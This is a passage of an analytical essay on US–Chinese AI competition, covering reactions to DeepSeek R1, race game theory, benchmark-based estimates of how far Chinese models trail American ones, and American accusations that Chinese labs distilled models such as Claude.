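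Other people thought the controls had already failed. The Internet Governance Project called DeepSeek the "clearest, most unambiguous failure" of American policy towards Chinese technology. In Froman's collection, Rush Doshi divides commentators into "downplayers", who suspected DeepSeek of having chips it could not admit to, and "hypers", who thought it had found ways to manage with few chips. DeepSeek's own chief executive disagreed with the hypers. ChinaTalk noted that he had said in an interview that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

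A third group took R1 as proof that restraint was pointless. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. Wheeler (2025) criticized this sort of reasoning and predicted that people would use DeepSeek as an excuse to eliminate domestic oversight. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* asks how many people had supported a pause because they believed that only Western labs were serious. When commenters objected, its author replied that there was now proof that China was not pausing.

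Goldstein and Salib drew nearly the opposite conclusion in March. They argued that a close race is a bad bet, not that America would lose one. If the winner of a ten-mile race gets $50 million and the loser is shot, a runner with a lead of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel.

Their reasoning fits in one line. Let *G* be what a country gains by dominating the other, *L* what it loses by being dominated, and *p* its chance of winning. If cancelling is worth zero, racing is worthwhile only when

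$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75%. A strong Chinese competitor lowers America's chance of winning, which makes racing less attractive. Goldstein and Salib suggested that the US and China instead run a lab together, with equal control, and split the profits equally as tax revenue.

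But their article first casts doubt on whether China had caught up, and then argues for cooperation on the assumption that it had. If America was still well ahead, their own analogy gives it a reason to race. Their case also depends on a truce being available. Amodei told Schneider that he was sceptical because, as he understood it, American delegations had found little interest in AI safety on the Chinese side. He still thought agreements might make things 10% safer, and that this was worth having. A single American lab also can't end the race, because its rivals would keep going if it dropped out.

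### The crossover point

Amodei's explanation of why R1 followed o1 so quickly is the most useful part of his essay for judging these reactions. He called early 2025 a "crossover point", when reasoning models were still so cheap to train that companies with very different budgets could match one another.

Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, independently reached a similar view. The method behind OpenAI's o1 was fairly simple, though when OpenAI showed the model in September 2024, many observers assumed the method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. Ball argued that a discovery of this kind "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". Chips would matter more later, to train larger reasoning models and to run them for millions of people.

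Amodei's guess that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose the leader always spends *k* times as much on training as the follower, the follower's budget stays the same, and it learns about every improvement at once. It will match the leader's present model when costs have fallen by a factor of *k*, so

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\log k}{\log 4}$$

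The last column shows what happens if costs only halve each year.

| Leader's spending compared with follower's | Lag if costs fall fourfold a year | Lag if costs halve each year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | None |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 80 months |

R1 belongs near the top row because DeepSeek's delay was mostly the time it took to work out the method. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which would imply a lag of six to ten months. That is close to his estimate of seven to ten months for V3, but the match may be a coincidence, because how many chips a company has differs from how many it uses for one model.

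The table also shows that a large disadvantage in spending delays a replacement but doesn't prevent one. A follower with a hundredth of the budget would still arrive in a little over three years if ideas kept spreading. The last column, which puts numbers on the slipstream argument, matters most for a joint slowdown. If American labs make many of the discoveries that bring costs down, costs would fall more slowly once those labs slowed, and a follower would take longer to reach even the models that already existed.

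Amodei expected the crossover to end quickly, and he may have been right about reasoning models. But new training methods will presumably keep appearing, and a Chinese lab that fell behind on one could catch up cheaply at the start of the next if it had a strong enough base model.

### What R1 was evidence about

R1 was good evidence that there were more capable developers than most people had thought. How much that changes the baseline depends on who stops. Using Amodei's count, these are the companies that would be left to build near-frontier models:

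| | By the count before DeepSeek | With DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| One American lab stops | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| All the American labs stop | 0 | 1 |

Having one outside competitor instead of none makes a big difference to a joint slowdown by American labs, but one more competitor makes little difference if a single lab stops, because the other American labs would still be building. People cited R1 as proof that no single American lab should hold back, although it mattered much less to that decision than to a joint slowdown.

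R1 also showed that the lag in a new training method could be as short as four months, when many had expected years. And it suggested that a Chinese company could quickly take over some of an American lab's customers. Ball reports that DeepSeek's app topped Apple's list of most downloaded apps within a week, ahead of ChatGPT, and that o1 cost 27 times as much to use as R1. But downloading an app is easy, and serving all those people for years takes many chips.

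R1 was much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese lab could lead. Someone who believed DeepSeek would soon have invented reasoning models without OpenAI would have expected something like R1 a few months after o1, and so would someone who believed DeepSeek could only follow. Its release therefore shouldn't have changed either person's mind much. Stratechery wrote at the time that DeepSeek led in efficiency, which is not the same as leading overall.

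It is harder to judge how much DeepSeek depended on American labs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek's paper showed that the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This admission from a competitor is evidence against the view that Chinese labs can only copy. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked. Thompson also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, and complained that the leading labs were paying the whole cost of frontier development while everyone else benefited for free.

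A $294,000 training run also could not show whether DeepSeek would keep up when such runs cost hundreds of millions. A reply to Amodei on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, argues that Chinese open models had caught up with closed American ones and, given their momentum, might soon take the lead. That momentum came from a period when progress was unusually cheap, so it is a poor basis for the forecast. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviewed both DeepSeek and Kimi K2, a later Chinese model, and found no strong evidence that China used compute more efficiently than America. It attributes this to how quickly advances in one country spread to the other.

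R1 also gave little evidence of what China would do if American labs slowed down or stopped, because it was built while they were still racing. As one commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* pointed out, people had observed that Chinese AI was close behind, but the claim that China would not follow a Western pause was still only a theory.

Leahy explained his failed forecast differently. He said that only American companies had been driving the race in 2023, and that other actors had since joined it. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher*, he accepted that R1 was as intelligent as o1. He had an obvious motive to explain his mistake away, but if his explanation is right, American labs helped to create the competitor that they now cite as a reason to continue. DeepSeek influenced American labs too. After R1, Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor"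 and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

### What would settle the disagreement

The readings of early 2025 make different predictions, so later events can help to choose between them.

| Reading | Events that would support it | Events that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: many labs can match a new method only while it is cheap | Chinese labs fall further behind as spending on reasoning models rises | They stay equally close with far less compute |
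| Restraint is pointless because China will build it anyway | A Chinese lab reaches a major capability first, or without an American model to follow | Chinese labs keep arriving second, and take longer when American labs reveal less |
| Export controls have failed | Chinese labs get chips on the American scale, or stop needing them | Chinese labs delay or shrink models for lack of chips |
| Goldstein and Salib: a close race favours cooperation | Both governments accept limits that each can check as the gap narrows | The gap narrows and both governments reject a workable agreement |

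Some of these tests are less conclusive than others. A steady lag could mean that Chinese labs need little compute, or that they have many American models to learn from. And if the two governments failed to cooperate, Goldstein and Salib could still argue that cooperation would have been wiser.

Gwern set himself dated tests in November 2024. After six months, he asked, where would the research result everyone was rushing to imitate have come from? After 12 months, would the world's best AI data centre be in mainland China? After 18 months, would people be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one? R1 made the first question a close call because researchers everywhere rushed to imitate it, but it was itself a response to o1. The other two tests are stricter because a lab can pass them only by leading.

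The most informative test would be whether a Chinese lab could soon match a capability that American labs had kept entirely secret. The Chinese lab would have no model to copy and no announcement showing that the capability was possible, so its success would be much better evidence than R1 that it could replace an American lab.

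## How far behind American models have Chinese models been since?

Estimates of the lag since R1 range from a few weeks to almost a year. Much of the spread comes from how people measure the lag, because different measures can produce both estimates for the same Chinese model.

### What counts as a month behind

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a Chinese model's score on a test and look up when an American model first scored as high. This involves several choices, each of which can change the result by months.

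The choice of release date can double the estimated gap. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and made it available to customers in April 2025, and Epoch AI lists both dates. Qwen3 was therefore seven months behind o3's announcement but only a little over three months behind its release, although the version OpenAI announced may have differed slightly from the one it sold.

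The measured lag also depends on which American model counts as the match, since two models rarely get identical scores. The lag is shorter if the match is the first American model that did at least as well than if it is the last one that did slightly worse. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's best models and measure the time between the curves. This method is less sensitive to the timing of any one release, but it can hide a real change of pace.

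Most published lags look backwards, measuring how long ago American models were where Chinese ones are now. Someone who wants to know what would follow if American labs stopped needs the forward lag, which is how long Chinese labs will take to get where American ones are now. If the gap is *g* points, the leader gains *a* points a year and the follower gains *b*, then in years

$$\text{backward lag} = \frac{g}{a}, \qquad \text{forward lag} = \frac{g}{b}$$

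scaling01 estimated that in mid-2026 Anthropic was gaining about 18 points a year on Epoch's index (excluding a model called Mythos Preview) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI about 14. At those rates, a seven-point gap would mean a backward lag of 4.7 months, the time Anthropic took to gain those points, and a forward lag of six months, the time Moonshot would need to gain them. The forward lag is a forecast that assumes the follower keeps up its speed after the leader stops. People who think Chinese labs' progress depends on American labs' progress will doubt that assumption.

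The choice of scale makes the biggest difference. On Epoch's index, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on any one test of

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

where *D* is the test's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%, and *s* is how steeply scores rise around that point. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

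Suppose two models have capabilities of 145 and 150, and *s* is 0.2. On a test with a difficulty of 145, they score 50% and 73%. On a test with a difficulty of 125, they score 98% and 99%. A Chinese model can therefore seem to catch up with an American one just because the test has become too easy for both.

### The seven-month average

Around the turn of 2026, Epoch AI reported that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. (Counting from o3's release would put Qwen3 just under that minimum, so Epoch evidently counts a little differently.)

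These are the scores of R1 and some of its successors, with American models for comparison:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| *o3-mini* | *OpenAI* | *January 2025* | *141.0* | *138.0–142.8* |
| *o3* | *OpenAI* | *April 2025* | *146.8* | *144.5–148.8* |
| R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 141.8 | 139.0–143.8 |
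| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 138.5 | 135.1–143.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| *Gemini 3 Pro* | *Google DeepMind* | *November 2025* | *154.0* | *151.5–159.4* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

After R1, DeepSeek improved more slowly than had seemed likely. Its score rose about five points between R1 and V3.2, which came out more than ten months later. Gemini 3 Pro, meanwhile, scored 13 points more than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released a few days after R1. Alibaba overtook DeepSeek in July, and then the best Chinese score barely moved for the rest of the year. Each month without a better Chinese model added a month to the lag. Counting from o3's release, the lag grew from just over three months in July to seven and a half in December.

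The margins of error are wide. Kimi K2 Thinking's covers about four points, or about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, so a difference of a month or two between individual models doesn't mean much.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

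The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. CAISI's job includes assessing foreign competitors, so it has an interest in the results, but its two estimates of the overall lag fall on either side of Epoch's average.

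### The shock of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index in a post titled *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). K3 scored 57 points, one more than Claude Opus 4.8 and within three of the leader.

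Washington reacted to this somewhat as it had to DeepSeek. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow counted a new model from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, as part of the same advance.

Moonshot published its own results on 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tests were about images or agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. None involved long documents, hacking or serious mathematics. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

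From these and other results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, two OpenAI models from earlier in the year. K3 was much closer to the frontier on the Intelligence Index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives another estimate, using the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis designed this index to compare models released years apart, using the same kind of statistics as Epoch. The table shows how far behind K3 was by each method.

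| Method | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Intelligence Index, fitted curves | 2.9 |
| Progress Index, first American model to score as high | 3.1 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, fitted curves | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index, forecast time for a Chinese lab to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

The Intelligence Index gave 58% of its weight to agentic work and short programming tasks, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems a fair explanation of why the numbers differ. K3 was a few weeks behind at the work most customers pay for and about five months behind in general ability.

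The long-run forecasts differ even more. If July's trends had continued, Chinese models would have overtaken American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on Epoch's index.

Lags measured from public release dates can be too short, as Mythos Preview in the last row shows. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's closest model on general release was Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and scores about a point lower on Epoch's index. A lag measured from Fable 5's release therefore misses about three and a half months when Anthropic already had a model as good. Chinese labs presumably also hold finished models for a while before releasing them, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend about a month longer on safety testing.

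That delay matters less when judging whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Fable 5 came out at most 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos.

### How much of the autumn gap came from new tests?

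Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) gives its score on the Intelligence Index as 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index, and the gap between the two models grew to 12 points.

By early December the gap was 18 points. In the essay *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), 祁 (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Kimi ranked 12th, and nearly all of the top ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

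| | Best American model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests, October | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| New tests, October | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| New tests, December | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points in about six weeks. Nine of those points came from changes to the tests and six from better American models. Earlier changes to the index had been just as disruptive. K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 by October.

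The company publishes each test's weight, so readers can see where the new 12-point gap came from. The table uses the company's scores, except for Kimi's FrontierCode score, which is from 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
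| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests together | 50% | | | About 0.4 |

All four tests at the top are new or revised. The other half of the index is mostly tests kept from the old version, and the two models scored almost the same on that half.

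One explanation is that Moonshot had, deliberately or not, trained Kimi for the kinds of tests in the old index. Artificial Analysis had said in September that it was giving more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming", and tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight in the October version. The other explanation is that the new tests are harder and measure abilities that Kimi never had.

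The second has more support. Kimi's largest deficits are on difficult science and expert knowledge, as one would expect if it were a weaker model overall. On FrontierCode, which is entirely private, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, almost the same as Kimi, and DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash beat both with 28%. In July, K3 had come second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work such as making spreadsheets and presentations, with 1543 points to 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

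If the new tests are better measures, the gap was already closer to 12 points than to the three the old tests showed. 祁 takes roughly this view, arguing that the new version may have exposed weaknesses the older tests missed.

Nobody can convert the 18 points directly into months because the company re-scored only the newest models on the new tests, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. On the Progress Index, which does allow a conversion, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. At release, R1 had been 130 days behind and K3 had been 95 days behind.

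A three-month lag and an 18-point gap can both be right, because American models improved very quickly in the autumn. Between the start of September and 3 December, the best American score on the Progress Index rose from about 337 (Kimi K3.1 Pro's current score) to 368.

### Do Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar work?

If developers have trained their models to pass particular benchmarks, the scores are a poor guide to whether one model could replace another. One way to check for this is to give a model a new version of a test it already does well on. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has new questions every year, and people found the 2025 paper about as hard as the 2024 one.

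DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 89.3% on the 2024 questions and 76.0% on the 2025 ones, while o3 scored 90.3% and 88.3%. The gap between the two models grew from 1 point to 12. V3 fell from 39.2% to 26.0%. Seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their original scores, compared with 10% for 12 Western models.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost almost nothing, and GPT-4o lost more than any Chinese model. A second set of measurements showed a much smaller difference between the two groups, and a third showed hardly any. The models also date from 2025, and Chinese labs may have improved since.

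Practical experience supports the same conclusion. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves, and K3's combined score was higher than Fable 5's. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. In July, K3 also took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

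According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Chinese labs may therefore take longer to reach some of the capabilities people worry about most than a general index suggests.

### The case that the gap is small

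Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test in the revised Intelligence Index, which was the highest score of any model. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run a model. scaling01 singles out this skill because faster kernels make research cheaper. A model that writes kernels well can therefore help its developer catch up.

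Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into eras, each beginning when an American lab introduces a new kind of model, and measure how long open models take to match it. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months, from the preview of o1 to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. For agentic models, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

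They conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for that, especially as six months is well over half of 8.5 months, and Meta, an American company, did the catching up in the first era. The reasoning figure also depends on their choice of tests. On the Progress Index, the original R1 had already matched the preview of o1 after 130 days.

Some of the smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reports that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

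But in October an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the revised Intelligence Index, 45% below the leader's 58. A percentage gap is a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, because it depends heavily on which tests are included and how close the models are to full marks. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimates that China is two to three months behind, which is easier to compare with other estimates and is close to Raschka's.

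The number of Chinese labs is better evidence that China will stay close. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies competing at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies releasing competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan. Gul argues that China would keep competing even if one or two of its labs failed.

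Epoch's scores for 2025 show Alibaba and Moonshot moving ahead of DeepSeek, which had a slow year. The lag for China as a whole is therefore shorter, and probably steadier, than for any one Chinese company. Whether a Chinese lab could replace an American one depends on how good the leading Chinese lab is, and the leader changes often.

Chinese models can also win customers without being the best. China Daily reports that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the 30 days to early October, handling about 85 trillion tokens. Many developers evidently find a cheap model good enough. This price advantage may be shrinking. 祁 points out that some OpenAI and Google models now combine high scores with low prices.

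### The best current estimate

A reasonable estimate is that publicly available Chinese models were three to eight months behind American ones in December 2026, and most likely five or six months behind in general ability. The low end is Raschka's figure of 93 days, the most recent measurement. The high end is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, which is older and describes a weaker model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag may be somewhat shorter than it was in 2023 to 2025, but Epoch's average of seven months is still within the range, so the evidence doesn't show that the lag has fallen sharply.

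The lag also varies by task, from close to zero on some programming tests to probably longer than average in hacking and difficult science. Counting from when American labs first have a model internally would add some months to all of these figures, perhaps as many as the three and a half between Mythos Preview's first use at Anthropic and the release of Fable 5.

The forward lag is the least certain and matters most for a joint slowdown. It is probably longer than the backward lag, because the best American models pulled further ahead in the autumn. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its launch, assuming that Chinese labs kept improving at their recent pace. Matching it would take longer if that pace depends on copying American models or if the labs run short of chips.

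## How much of Chinese progress comes from American models?

Any forecast of when a Chinese lab would match today's best American models requires an assumption about where the lab's progress comes from. A lab that relies on its own research should progress at about the same speed whatever American labs do, but one that trains on American models' outputs may not. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of this kind of training, called distillation, since January 2025. They have published good evidence that it happens, much weaker evidence of how much it contributes to progress, and almost none about how DeepSeek made V3 and R1.

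### What one model can learn from another

The simplest way for a developer to benefit from a stronger model is to train its own model to reproduce the stronger model's answers. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working behind an answer, are more useful, because a model trained only on the solutions to hard problems learns little about how to reach them.

The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work. The weaker model writes several attempts at a task, the stronger one scores them, and the developer trains the weaker model on the attempts that score well, so it learns from its own writing instead of the stronger model's. Finally, the stronger model can invent the tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers using Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

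Epoch AI points out that people use the word "distillation" loosely for all this. In the original technique, the student model *S* learns the probability that the teacher *T* gives to every possible next token *v*, by minimising

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the token the teacher picked, *y*, so the sum reduces to a single term, −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*). If the teacher gave "therefore" a probability of 60% and "so" 30%, the original technique would pass on both numbers, but the customer sees only one word. Distilling from the chosen tokens alone therefore takes more text, although still not very much. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

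DeepSeek has shown what distillation can achieve by using R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The scores are percentages, with GPT-4o included for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
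| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| *GPT-4o* | *9.3* | *74.6* | *49.9* |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o easily on both mathematics tests but lost badly on science, and none of the students beat R1 on any test. Distillation evidently transfers a narrow skill much more readily than broad knowledge, so a well-chosen benchmark can make a distilled model look better than it is in general.

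That last result is expected, because imitation doesn't reward answers better than the teacher's. Using the teacher as a grader can help a little more, since a model can often identify a better answer than it could write, but the student still has to produce that answer. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a model normally needs large-scale reinforcement learning, based on its own trial and error, to reason well in many settings. A lab that wants its model to overtake the teacher has to build and pay for that training itself.

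### From suspicion to formal accusation

Reports appeared in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but OpenAI did not publish any.

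DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the revised R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model, V3, had picked up AI-generated text from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that they pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

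Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but he concluded from other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 that its recipe probably worked well enough without those examples.

R1-Zero supports Tunstall's view, since it learned to reason from problems with checkable answers and had no worked solutions to imitate. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so there were no full traces to copy. But DeepSeek's denial is fairly narrow. It concerns OpenAI and not other American labs, and the statement about web pages covers only pretraining. DeepSeek also has not published the training data needed to check its claims.

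American companies made much more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. Mahmood's written testimony to the committee in April quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies including DeepSeek used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American capabilities. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

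Anthropic went further and published numbers. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs:

- DeepSeek made over 150,000. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade responses against a checklist, and to suggest harmless replies to politically sensitive questions.
- Moonshot made over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer use, images and agentic work. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
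- MiniMax made over 13 million, on agentic coding and the use of tools.

The MiniMax case is the most revealing because Anthropic caught it while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax apparently wanted whatever the latest American model could do, since a lab that only wanted a lot of decent text would have had little reason to hurry.

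The US government then took up the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, Kratsios says in the memo that the copied models appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, which is a weaker claim than saying they match in general. The State Department also sent its diplomats a cable warning about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

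The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They conclude that distillation is "the critical core" of the companies' model development. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

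In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compiled the companies' figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper adds a fourth company, Alibaba, to Anthropic's three. Anthropic had said in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba made over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. At that average rate of about 640,000 a day, they would have passed DeepSeek's recorded total in under six hours. SCSP describes all of these figures as a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

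### The accusers' interests

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and a customer who believes Kimi is a copy of Claude may be less inclined to switch to it. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. It says people have mistaken progress that came from copying for proof that Chinese labs can overcome the controls through innovation.

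Many people were unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement makes the company look hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's staff sent Claude 150,000 questions.

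The accused companies have financial interests too. After releasing K3, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong, and a reputation for copying could lower the share price.

The number of accusers also makes the evidence look broader than it is. SCSP's 44.8 million exchanges are Anthropic's count, and the government agencies do not explain where their figures come from. The only detailed figures on volume come from Anthropic and cover only its own models. They are probably about right, because Anthropic can count traffic on its own service better than anyone else and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It is in a much worse position to judge its larger claim, that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, because it cannot see what those labs did with the data.

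### What the numbers prove about DeepSeek

Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges and does not connect them with V3 or R1, which were more than a year old when Anthropic published its report. The report is evidence that DeepSeek was willing to distil American models, but it contains no direct evidence of how DeepSeek made V3 and R1, the models that caused the alarm.

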